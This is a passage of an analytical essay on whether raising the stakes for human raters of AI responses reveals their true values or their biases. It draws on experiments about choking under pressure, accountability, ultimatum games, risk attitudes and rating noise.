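Suppose a rater compares two answers to a woman who has just had a positive mammogram. One gives her risk of cancer as about 8%, which is correct given the figures above, and the other gives it as 80%. A rater who ignores base rates will prefer the second answer, and the Nairobi results suggest that a large bonus would rarely change that. Under the proposal, this stable choice would count as a value, and the AI would learn to frighten patients with a risk estimate ten times too high. But the rater wants the patient to have the right number and chose the wrong one only because they can't tell which is right.

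We can confidently call this an error only because the problem has a correct answer, which is why Enke and colleagues chose such tasks. If raters still prefer long or agreeable responses at high pay, they may value those qualities, or they may be making an error that more effort doesn't correct.

How much a developer learns from a preference that persists at high pay depends on how often biases also persist. Suppose that raters' preference for length is equally likely to be a value or a bias, and that values always survive higher pay. If only one bias in six survived, a preference that survived would have an 86% chance of being a value. In Nairobi, however, high pay made no significant difference in five of the six tasks. If raters' biases survive at that rate, the chance is only 55%, compared with 50% before the test. Raters' biases may respond to pay more often than the biases in those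 tasks did, but a developer would need evidence of that before treating persistence as a sign that a preference is a value.

A developer could learn more by giving raters the skill they lack. Raters who saw the mammogram figures as counts of women might switch to the 8% answer without any bonus, which would show that their earlier choice was a mistake. To test for a bias toward length, the developer could mark every sentence in the longer response that only repeats an earlier one. A rater who then switched to the shorter response had probably mistaken repetition for substance. If the rater still chose the longer one, that mistake would be a less likely explanation, though they might be making another.

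## How pressure and anxiety can make judgment worse

The proposal treats high-stakes ratings as a better guide to what raters value than low-stakes ratings, but the reverse may be true if higher stakes make raters judge worse. Pressure could worsen their judgment by disturbing their concentration, encouraging wishful thinking, giving them a reason to please a reviewer, or wearing them down over weeks of work.

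### Choking

People *choke under pressure* when they do worse because doing well matters more. The best-known experiments on choking and money are in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, which appeared as a working paper in 2005 and in a journal in 2009.

In the first experiment, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games. Three tested motor skills, for example by having players steer a steel ball through a maze. Two tested concentration, for example by asking players to recall the last three digits of a sequence that stopped without warning. In the sixth, players fitted nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. The researchers randomly assigned each player a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and paid half that for a merely good result. For comparison, the average person in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month.

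| Top prize per game | Games with a "very good" result | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| 40 rupees | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| 400 rupees | 6.3% | 19.5% |

A quarter of those playing for 4 rupees fitted all nine pieces within the two minutes that earned the full prize, but nobody playing for 400 rupees did. The researchers had thought that high pay might not hurt scores in the concentration games, but those scores fell too.

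In the second experiment, 24 MIT students did two tasks at both low and high pay. One was to find the two numbers in a grid of twelve that add up to 10, and the other was to press two keys alternately as fast as possible. For four minutes of either task, students could earn about $30 at low pay and $300 at high pay. They did better at key-pressing when the pay was high, so they were evidently trying harder, but they did worse at adding.

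The third experiment created pressure with an audience instead of money. At the University of Chicago, 39 students had one minute per round to solve three anagrams, earning 33 cents for each one they solved. They solved an average of 1.16 per round in private and 0.67 when standing in front of the group.

Ariely and colleagues describe several possible reasons that pressure makes people perform worse. In a 1908 experiment, animals learned fastest when the shocks they were trying to avoid were medium in strength, which suggests that performance peaks at medium arousal. Pressure can also make people monitor movements they normally make automatically, as when a golfer starts thinking about the swing. It can narrow their attention, and the thought of the money can distract them. Monitoring automatic movements probably matters little for raters. Narrowed attention could matter more, because a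 nervous rater might check every sentence for factual errors and not notice that the response answers the wrong question.

The students in Nairobi did not choke in this way, although they could earn more than a month's income. They solved written problems and spent longer on them when the bonus was high, while most of the Indian games tested physical control or allowed little time. Rating without a strict time limit is more like the Nairobi task.

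### How often high pay causes choking

Later studies of similar tasks give mixed results. In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) gave the MIT adding task to 144 students in Chile. High pay was again ten times low pay, and students could earn up to about $300, roughly a month's pay for a research assistant. They solved an average of 6.2 grids at low pay and 5.8 at high pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

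Other students had up to 20 minutes to practise first, and high pay raised their scores by 9%. It raised scores by 12% among students who had answered an advertisement for people who were fast at adding up numbers. Professional raters are probably more like these two groups, since they apply for the work and get plenty of practice.

In *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020) paid 149 people in Denmark either 2 or 10 kroner for each correct answer in the adding task and an anagram task. The higher rate made no significant difference to their scores. The researchers also reanalysed the MIT adding data and found a correlation of 0.35 between lower pay and better scores. An effect that large would very probably have shown up in their own study. But 10 kroner is about €1.30, so their participants were under less pressure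 than students who might win $300.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz describe two studies that both used questions resembling an IQ test but found opposite effects of higher pay. In Israel, participants did better when a correct answer earned 1 or 3 shekels than when it earned nothing or a tenth of a shekel. In Germany, participants who earned 1 cent per answer did better than those who earned 50 cents.

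The original MIT study had 24 students, each with four results (two tasks at two levels of pay). The researchers appear to have analysed these 96 results as if they came from 96 different people, which would make the significance levels unreliable.

Journals have also retracted two of Ariely's other papers over concerns about their data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that the second retraction, of a 2002 paper on deadlines, came days after the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had tampered with the data. Two more of his papers carry expressions of concern. The study of large stakes is not one of these four papers.

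Averaged over more experiments, the effect of money on performance seems small, whether it helps or hurts. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. They corrected for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals prefer to report striking results. One sign of this bias is that imprecise studies report larger effects, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant.

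After the correction, the average effect of financial incentives on performance was close to zero in field experiments and a correlation of 0.07 in laboratory experiments (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). Yechiam and Zeif found an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations when people were paid for accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 and falls within that interval. The size of the benefit is still disputed, since a review of 17 studies that Macera cites found that performance pay raised output by 0.36 standard deviations.

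If high pay usually caused choking, the average effect should be negative, but an average near zero could still include some people who improve and others who get worse. About 40% of the students in Macera's main group did better at high pay, even though the average fell slightly. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *The Impact of Risk Aversion and Stress on the Incentive Effect*, found that performance pay was less effective for people who disliked risk, and that about 16.5% of participants did not improve at all. *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure* (2018) found that how much people choked in a motor task depended on how strongly they disliked losses and on whether they were trying to win money or avoid losing it.

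Such mixed reactions are a problem for the proposal, which requires everyone's bias to move in the same direction.

### Believing what one hopes

Anxiety about an outcome can also change what people believe. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues asked a total of 1,714 participants across five experiments to recognise patterns. Participants were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. The researchers interpret this as wishful thinking, in which people reduce their anxiety by believing they have seen a harmless pattern.

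The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. It disappeared when patterns could lead to gains instead of losses, which suggests that it comes from negative emotions rather than a general tendency to see whatever pays best. Paying more for accuracy reduced the effect only when more effort could make the pattern less ambiguous.

Most raters have little reason to fear the outcome, because it affects someone else. But suppose a rater who has just found a lump in her breast compares two answers about breast lumps. One stresses that most lumps are harmless, and the other that she should see a doctor soon. She may find the first more convincing because she wants it to apply to her. The experiments tested pattern recognition, which is very different from comparing medical advice, but they found that ambiguity made wishful thinking stronger, and medical advice is often ambiguous.

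Under the proposal, this kind of bias would look like a real preference. If the rater preferred reassurance at high stakes but not when the question was about a stranger's sprained ankle, it would seem that carelessness had hidden one of her values at low stakes. Paying her for accuracy might help if one answer contained a mistake she could find by reading more closely. It would help less if both answers were accurate and differed only in emphasis.

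### Looking for reasons to accept

Large payments can change which information people look for before they decide. Many countries limit payments for egg donation and clinical trials, partly because lawmakers worry that money distorts people's decisions. Ambuehl (2017) tested this idea in two experiments in *An Offer You Can't Refuse?*. In one, described in econlife's *the impact of monetary incentives on decisions* (2015), 671 people could earn between $3 and $30 for eating insects. Some first chose a video to watch, and those offered more money tended to choose the one in favor of eating insects.

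Ambuehl points out that a rational person could do the same, so this isn't necessarily self-deception. Someone who refuses by mistake forgoes more money when the offer is $30 than when it is $3, so it makes sense to look harder for reasons to accept.

If accuracy pay gives raters the same bonus for a correct choice whichever response it favours, they have no financial reason to look for evidence that favours one response. They do have a reason if one verdict pays more, as it did for the Indian loan officers who earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection.

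Higher payments can also attract different people. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022), in *Who Opts In*, found that higher payments disproportionately attract people who find it hard to learn about a transaction, and who are therefore more likely to be disappointed. If a developer advertised high-stakes rating as a separate job, the applicants might likewise find the judgments harder than the low-stakes raters did. Macera's self-selected students differed in a more useful way, perhaps because the advertisement described the task and not the pay. The developer can avoid both effects by recruiting all the raters first and then assigning the stakes at random.

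### Judging for an audience

In the Chicago experiment, students solved about 40% fewer anagrams when they had an audience. But they did not have to explain their answers, and having to justify a judgment can sometimes improve it.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to explain their judgments to others. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments.

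Even then, the effect depends on the bias. Accountability tends to weaken biases that come from hasty thinking, such as relying too much on first impressions, but it does little to reduce errors that people need special training to avoid, such as base-rate neglect.

Expecting to justify a judgment can strengthen some biases, including the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. Suppose people predict high grades for a student who studies 30 hours a week, but lower their prediction when they also learn that the student plays tennis. People who expect to justify their prediction may try harder to use all the information they have, including the tennis.

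Raters might treat padding in the same way. A rater who skims may favor the longer response because it looks thorough, while one who expects questions from a supervisor may read every line and feel obliged to give some credit for each point, including the irrelevant ones. Accountability could then replace one cause of length bias with another, and the ratings might hardly change.

People who know what their audience thinks before they commit themselves tend to move towards the audience's view, which is easier than preparing to defend a different one. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they said.

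A rater who knows the reviewer's taste can therefore easily avoid criticism by matching it. Suppose raters choose the longer response 70% of the time when nobody checks their work. If they expect a check by a supervisor who likes short answers, the figure might fall to 50%, and the 20-point difference would count as bias under the proposal. If the supervisor likes detail, the figure might rise to 85%, and the same method would show no length bias. The raters' values could be the same in all three cases.

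Raters can learn a reviewer's taste from months of corrections even if the reviewer never states it. Paying raters for agreeing with one another similarly encourages them to guess what others think. A developer could reduce this problem by assigning reviewers at random and asking them to assess the rater's reasons instead of the verdict. To measure it, the developer could tell one random group of raters that their reviewer prefers short answers and another that their reviewer prefers detail, if reviewers with both tastes were available. Any systematic difference between the groups' ratings would show the influence of the reviewer's taste. Asking raters for a second judgment that the reviewer will never see would help show whether their opinions had changed or only the ratings they submitted for review.

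### Strain that builds up during rating work

Pressure can also build up over weeks or months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could change raters' emotions, attention and self-control for long enough to affect the preference data. They call this change a *rater state shift*. The shift becomes a bias when a recorded choice reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgment about the responses.

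Their specific hypothesis, which they have not yet tested, is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings, validate them without conditions, and delay practical advice. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who compare AI responses. Some raters may also do moderation work, but public sources don't show how often they do or whether the strain carries over to their rating work.

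Strain could shift the judgments of many raters at once, because large groups often work for the same vendor, under the same rules and schedules, and see similar material. If a fraction f of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall rate rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of judgments come from strained raters and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair of responses that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 in favor of the comforting one. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but would not remove the shift.

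This would happen even if each rater's condition were independent of everyone else's. When raters' conditions are correlated, extra ratings add less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Ratings from those 1,000 people would be about as informative as ratings from 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for AI raters, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

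Training can amplify a shift of three percentage points, which adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two responses' rewards. At k = 3, the stronger level of training in Shapira and colleagues' example, an AI that had been equally likely to give either response would give the comforting one 59% of the time.

The most direct test would use companies' records to see whether raters increasingly prefer comforting responses as they see more distressing material. Outsiders can't usually get those records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan an audit of finished AI models. The audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. If the hypothesis is right, models trained on strained raters' choices should be especially comforting when the user is distressed, not just warmer in general.

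A planned pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B to test whether the measurements are reliable. Neither the pilot nor the audit could show that strained raters caused the pattern, since a company may just have wanted a comforting chatbot.

Strain could also make it harder to compare ratings at low and high stakes. Suppose a developer raises the stakes by moving raters from questions about limericks to questions about self-harm. If raters then prefer more comforting responses, this may be because they think comfort matters more to someone in danger, or because the material upset them.

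### Telling anxiety from lack of effort

A rater who makes mistakes when the stakes are high may be too nervous to think clearly or may still not be trying. A larger bonus might help a rater who isn't trying but make a nervous rater's judgment worse, so a developer needs to find out which problem a rater has.

Response times can identify some raters who aren't trying, because nobody can read two long answers in five seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. In Enke and colleagues' study, students slowed down when pay was high but improved little, while in Macera's, students who had practised solved problems faster when pay was high and did better. Anxiety could also slow people down or make them rush.

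Asking raters separately about effort and nervousness would be an easy and direct way to distinguish the two. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz asked their participants about effort and enjoyment and found no significant difference between the two pay levels. But raters who worry about losing work may say that they tried hard and felt calm whether or not it is true. Their answers would be more credible if the company could not link them to individual raters.

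Physiological measures are harder to fake but don't separate effort from anxiety well. In the memory experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, people's pupils widened when they tried harder. Anxiety can widen pupils too, and both effort and anxiety can raise heart rate. A strong response suggests that the rater isn't indifferent, but doesn't show whether the rater is trying harder or is anxious. Most remote raters also lack the necessary equipment.

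Errors are more informative if the developer uses two kinds of test comparison. In the easy kind, a rater only has to pay attention, for example to notice that one response is in the wrong language. In the harder kind, the developer knows which response is better, but finding it takes thought. The MIT students did better at key-pressing and worse at adding when the pay was high. If anxiety affects raters in the same way, their errors should follow this pattern:

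| Rater at high stakes | Easy comparisons | Harder comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Still isn't trying | Many errors | About as many errors as at low stakes |
| Tries but lacks the skill | Few errors | About as many errors as at low stakes |
| Tries but is anxious | Few errors | More errors than at low stakes |

Severe anxiety could cause errors on easy comparisons too, and a rater may recognise the easy ones as tests and make an effort only on those. The developer should therefore check whether raters who report feeling nervous show the third pattern.

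The harder comparisons can also keep a developer from misjudging length bias. In the earlier example with two padded responses, the pull of length at low stakes was 1.0 in log-odds. If anxiety halves a rater's sensitivity β at high stakes, the pull falls to 0.5. The rater is noisier but just as biased, even though the length bias appears to have halved. If anxiety also doubles the weight the rater gives to length, the pull stays at 1.0, and the proposal would count it as a value. In both cases, the rater would get a test comparison right only 62% of the time, down from 73% at low stakes, and the developer could see from this drop that higher stakes had made the rater's judgment worse.

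## Real preferences that change when the stakes rise

The proposal treats a preference that fades at high stakes as a bias, which is right only if raters' values stay the same. But people who make no mistakes may still choose differently when more depends on the choice. They may have to give up more to act on a value, or they may want something different when the sums are large. In most experiments that test this, the stakes are personal, because participants keep the money their choices bring them.

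### Paying to refuse an unfair share

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but many people refuse small offers. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) reports that people on average see offers below 20 to 30% of the total as unfair.

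Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether people still refuse unfair offers when the sums are very large. They worked in Indian villages, where the largest total equalled 1,600 hours' wages. Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the researchers explained to them why a responder who wanted only money would accept almost nothing. As a result, 88% of offers were below 30% of the total. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, a survey of such experiments, give these rejection rates for one version of the game:

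| Total to share | Equivalent in wages | Share of offers that responders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours | 0% |

Proposers offered smaller percentages as the totals grew, so responders rejected less often even though the offers were less fair. The last row is based on few games. A blog summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports one rejection in 24 at the highest total, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. That would still be less than half the rate at the lowest total.

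Smaller increases have had weaker effects. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment in Slovakia in which the rejection rate fell from 17% to 9% as the total rose from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. The difference appeared only after people had played several rounds. Experiments that compared totals such as $10 and $30 mostly found no effect.

A responder with a constant dislike of unfairness could produce the Indian pattern. Suppose she is always offered 20% of the total, and would give up as much as 100 rupees to stop the proposer from profiting by such an offer. When the total is 20 or 200 rupees, refusing costs her 4 or 40 rupees, so she refuses. When it is 2,000 or 20,000, refusing would cost her 400 or 4,000, so she accepts. Her choice changes between the second game and the third, but refusing is worth 100 rupees to her in all four.

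The table can then be read as a demand curve for refusing unfair offers. If every offer had been exactly 20% of the stake, the table would show that 46% of responders would pay at least 4 rupees to refuse one, 36% at least 40, and 20% at least 400, and that nobody would pay 4,000.

This explanation holds only if the dislike of unfairness grows more slowly than the money. If the responder minded a thousand times as much when the proposer tried to keep 16,000 rupees instead of 16, she would refuse at every level. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a well-known model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which the satisfaction people get from fairness has an upper limit but their satisfaction from money does not, so money matters more to them once the sums are large enough.

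Another explanation is that many of the refusals at low stakes were careless, and people think harder when more money is at stake. A small brain-imaging study of 28 people in China provides some evidence against this, because higher stakes reduced refusals of unfair offers only when the proposer was a person, not a computer. Carelessness should affect responses to both, although people may have had little reason to refuse a computer's offer at any stakes.

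Under the proposal, the whole 46% would count as bias because it disappears at the highest stakes. An AI trained on the corrected data would learn that people don't mind unfair treatment. Similarly, a rater who dislikes a condescending tone may stop marking it down if disagreeing with the scoring panel would cost them a bonus.

A choice can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. When Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants, larger totals had almost no effect on the percentage that proposers offered in the ultimatum game (d = 0.02). In the *dictator game*, where the other person has to accept whatever they get, people gave slightly smaller percentages when the totals were larger (d = 0.14). Giving the same percentage of a larger total costs more in both games, but in the ultimatum game the proposer also loses more if the offer is rejected. These two effects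 may roughly cancel out. If so, a proposer who offers 40% of $10 could be acting mostly out of fairness, while one who offers 40% of $1,000 could be acting mostly out of fear of rejection.

### Caution that grows with the prize

People also take fewer risks when the prizes are larger. Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward Risk*, offered villagers in India a choice of gambles on a coin toss. In the middle-sized version, they could take 50 rupees for certain or choose a gamble. The safest gamble paid 45 rupees on heads and 95 on tails, and the riskiest paid nothing on heads and 200 on tails. The riskier gambles mostly paid more on average. Villagers had days to think about their choice and could discuss it with friends and relatives, as they would a farming decision.

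Binswanger then scaled every amount up or down. When the certain option was half a rupee, 34% of household heads in three villages chose one of the two riskiest gambles. That share fell to 20.5% at 5 rupees and 8.5% at 50. At 500 rupees, where the question was hypothetical, one person in 118 chose either of them.

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) compared real and hypothetical prizes. Participants, most of them American students, made ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both gambles, the chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose by 10 points each time, reaching 100% in the last. Someone who wanted only the highest average payout would choose the safe gamble four times and then switch to the risky one.

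The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. In the largest version, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144, and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9.

| Prizes | Safe choices when hypothetical | Safe choices when real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times larger | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times larger | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Only 19 people took part at 50 times the original prizes and 18 at 90 times. Critics also pointed out that participants always made the small-prize choices before the large real ones, which could have affected the results. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury therefore gave each person only one version. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the prizes were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were hypothetical, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

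### Taste, misjudged chances or blurred numbers

Holt and Laury explain the caution with a *utility function*, a formula for how much each sum of money is worth to a person. The one that best fits their data is

U(x) = [1 − exp(−0.029 × x^0.731)] / 0.029

where x is the prize in dollars. Under this formula, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

In one of the choices, both gambles have a 70% chance of their higher prize. At the original prizes, the safe gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × U(2.00) + 0.3 × U(1.60), or 1.55, and the risky one has 1.86, so the person chooses the risky one. At 90 times those prizes, the safe gamble has an expected utility of 24.4 and the risky one 22.5, so the person chooses the safe one. Over all ten choices, the formula gives five safe choices at the original prizes and seven at the largest, close to the averages of 5.2 and 7.2. The person's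 utility function is the same throughout, and none of these choices is a mistake.

In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) conclude instead from their own experiment that the shape of the function describing how people value money cannot explain why they become more cautious about larger gains. The main change is in how a majority of people weigh probabilities. Someone might treat a 10% chance of winning as if it were 20% when the prize is small, but closer to 10% when it is large. An earlier version of the study, *Rationality on the rise* (2008), describes the new weighting as more rational. If that is right, part of the risk-taking at low stakes was an error that larger sums reduced.

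Whether larger sums seem to reduce errors depends on the gamble. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) point out that larger gains in Fehr-Duda and colleagues' data lowered the typical price people put on a gamble, relative to its average payout, whatever the chance of winning. This moved prices closer to the average payout when the chance was small, because people had been overpricing those gambles, and further from it when the chance was large, because they had already been underpricing them. A researcher who counted any departure from the average payout as a mistake would therefore conclude that larger sums reduced errors when the chance of winning was small and increased them when it was large.

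Khaw and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which people want only to make as much money as possible but perceive the numbers imprecisely. Someone who is unsure how large a prize is can reduce their average error by guessing closer to the middle of the usual range. They might then bid $10 for a gamble worth $11.10 on average and $3 for one worth $2.78. Their bids look cautious for large prizes and risk-seeking for small ones, even though they neither like nor dislike risk.

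This explanation has the advantage of covering losses, where caution describes people's behavior poorly. Some studies have found that people facing a small chance of a loss take more risks as the possible loss grows. But the model is meant for sums that are small relative to a person's overall budget. Khaw and colleagues also expect the amount at stake to matter less when people choose between two options than when they name a price. Holt and Laury's participants chose between two options and could win hundreds of dollars, so imprecise perception seems less likely to explain their caution.

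The explanations matter because each gives a developer a different reason to trust or distrust high-stakes ratings. Suppose raters compare two answers to someone who has money to invest. One recommends an insured savings account and the other a fund of company shares. Raters prefer the fund when the person has $200 and the account when the person has $200,000. Here the stakes are the size of the outcome, and several readings are possible:

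- If the raters' choices follow a stable utility function, both verdicts reflect their values, and the AI should learn to give different advice about the two sums.
- If the raters weigh probabilities more accurately when the sum is large, the verdict about $200 contains more error.
- If the raters have an imprecise sense of the amounts, both verdicts may contain errors, in opposite directions.

The proposal would treat the high-stakes verdict as the true preference and apply it to both cases. If the first reading is right, this would make the AI too cautious about small sums.

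### Waiting for larger sums

People also tend to be more patient about larger sums, which economists call the *magnitude effect*. Someone might choose $10 today over $14 in a month, but $1,400 in a month over $1,000 today. These choices look inconsistent at first, because the later payment is 40% larger in both cases.

Someone might refuse to wait for an extra $4 but wait for an extra $400 because keeping track of a promised payment is a nuisance they would pay $5 to avoid. Waiting would then leave them $1 worse off in the first case and $395 better off in the second. But they may instead have dismissed $4 as too little to think about, and would regret it after making the same choice a hundred times. We can't tell from these two choices alone whether their impatience about the small sum was reasonable.

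The magnitude effect doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that pay did not make people more patient, because making a hypothetical payment real is a different change in stakes from making the payment larger.

### What people say and what they do

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended using hypothetical questions about large gambles. They assumed that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no special reason to disguise their preferences, but either assumption can fail.

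Holt and Laury's participants responded to hypothetical prizes of hundreds of dollars much as they did to real prizes of a few dollars, and did not foresee how cautious they would become when the large prizes were real. Binswanger's villagers also had trouble predicting their choices at first. Before they had played for 50 rupees, their predictions were more spread out than their real choices, with some people expecting to be bolder and others more cautious. After they had played, their hypothetical answers did not differ significantly from their real choices. Binswanger therefore used their hypothetical answers about 500 rupees, though with caution.

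People also usually say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. Analyses that pool many such comparisons generally find this gap, although its size varies widely with the product and with how researchers ask the question.

The second assumption is weakest when an answer reflects on a person's character. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study in which 45 people stated the smallest offer they would accept in ultimatum games of different sizes. For a hypothetical $1 million, the average was 10.5%. Taken literally, that means a typical participant would turn down $100,000 because the other person was keeping too much. Saying so costs the participant nothing, and in one version of the Indian experiment, nobody turned down a share of 20,000 rupees.

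*Taking games*, a meta-analysis, covers experiments in which participants decide how much of another person's money to take for themselves. They take less when the payoffs are hypothetical. In an early comparison that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, people dividing money also proposed fairer splits when the money was hypothetical. But an experiment in Indonesia found no significant difference between real and hypothetical offers, though responders were less likely to accept low offers when the money was hypothetical.

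Economists usually trust the real choice more. A person making one has to give something up to act on a principle, and feels the fear of losing instead of imagining it. This is a strong argument when the question is what people want for themselves. If a developer wants to know how much risk people will accept with their own savings, Holt and Laury's results are a good reason not to rely on what people say about imaginary money.

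The argument is weaker for questions about what would be right. Suppose someone says they would take $3 of a stranger's $10, but takes $6 when the money is real. They may have misjudged how selfish they are. They may also still believe that $3 was the right amount and have given in to temptation. Courts generally bar judges from cases in which they have a financial interest, because that interest could bias their opinion about who should win rather than make it more sincere.

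Defining a rater's values by careful and informed thought doesn't automatically favour either their hypothetical answer or the one they give when a real payment is at stake. The payment may make the rater think more carefully, but it also gives them something to gain. If, after thinking it over, they would want to keep that temptation out of the judgment, the hypothetical answer is closer to their values.

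### "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is better for me?"

Most raters judge responses that someone else will use. Giving them a personal stake can therefore change the question they are answering as well as how hard they try to answer it.

Suppose a student asks for help with an essay that is due tomorrow. One response asks what the student wants to argue and suggests an outline, while the other supplies a finished essay. When nothing depends on the choice, 70% of raters prefer the outline. The developer then recruits raters who are taking courses themselves and tells them that they will receive whichever kind of help they choose for their next assignment, and only 40% prefer the outline. Under the proposal, the 30-point drop would count as a bias towards outlines, and the AI would learn to write students' essays for them. But the raters may have answered two different questions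 correctly: which response is better for a student, and which would get their own assignment done sooner.

Sometimes "better for me" is close to the right question. A rater who has to cook from one of two recipes wants instructions that work, just as the user does, and will learn something from cooking that they couldn't learn from reading. It becomes the wrong question when the response affects other people, as when a user asks how to divide an inheritance, or when the rater's circumstances differ from the user's. For example, a rater who can't drive will choose the itinerary with more trains, even if the user asked for a road trip.

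Personal consequences could also make raters too cautious. Suppose one AI always gives dull but usable ideas for a birthday party, while another gives excellent ideas seven times out of ten and useless ones the rest of the time. A rater who must organise a party from a single response may sensibly choose the first AI, but a user who can ask again after a bad answer would be better off with the second. The developer should therefore not pass the rater's caution on to that user.

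A developer could check for self-interest by comparing raters whose interests conflict, such as landlords and tenants judging a rent dispute. If the two groups mostly agree when they judge for a stranger but disagree more when they will have to live under the rule they choose, self-interest has probably influenced their answers. If both groups instead move towards the same answer, they may have read more carefully, though a shared fear of bad outcomes could also explain the change.

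## Noise that looks like bias or like preference

Higher stakes can also change ratings even when raters' biases and values stay the same, because raters who take more care make fewer random errors. These errors average out over many judgments only if they fall equally on both sides of the true answer, which some common ways of collecting ratings prevent.

### Random answers on a bounded scale

Suppose everyone who reads a response carefully would give it 9 out of 10, but 30% of the ratings come from people who pick a number from 1 to 10 at random. The random picks average 5.5, so the overall average is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5.5, or 7.95. A response that careful readers would give 2 gets an average of 3.05. More ratings of the same kind would not bring either average closer to the score careful readers would give.

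If higher stakes cut the share of random answers to 10%, the averages move to 8.65 and 2.35. This happens because some of the low-stakes raters had not been reading, but the proposal would treat the shift as evidence that they were biased against good responses and in favour of bad ones.

Noise can reverse a ranking if raters give up on some responses more often than on others. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 10, a dense technical answer deserves a 9 and a simpler one deserves an 8. If 60% of the technical answer's ratings are random but only 10% of the simpler answer's are, the technical answer averages 6.9 and the simpler one 7.75, so raters seem to prefer simplicity.

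Using the median rating instead of the average would fix both examples, because the median for each response is still the rating that careful readers give. This works less well when careful readers disagree.

Random answers also pull percentages toward 50%. If careful raters call a type of response harmful 2% of the time, but 30% of raters answer yes or no at random, the recorded rate is about 16%. If careful raters would split 90–10 between two responses, the same share of random answers makes the split 78–22.

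### Close calls and the common ratio effect

Even people who read carefully make mistakes, mostly when two options are close in value. These mistakes can create patterns that look like a bias, and economists disagree about whether they explain one of the best-known findings about risk.

In a classic problem, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Most take the certain money. But when the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, many try for the $4,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, that can't change which option is better. Economists call this switch the *common ratio effect*, and many have explained it by a special attraction to certainty.

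*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise can produce the same switch. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noise is more likely to reverse the second choice. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option by 2 points in the first pair and therefore by 0.5 in the second. With β = 1, the standard choice formula implies that 88% choose the safer option in the first pair and 62% in the second. If errors in the two choices are independent, 33% switch from the safer option to the riskier one, and only 7% switch the other way.

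More care would not necessarily remove this false effect. If β doubles, the two figures become 98% and 73%, a drop of 25 points instead of 26. Because the drop barely shrinks, it would count as a value under the proposal.

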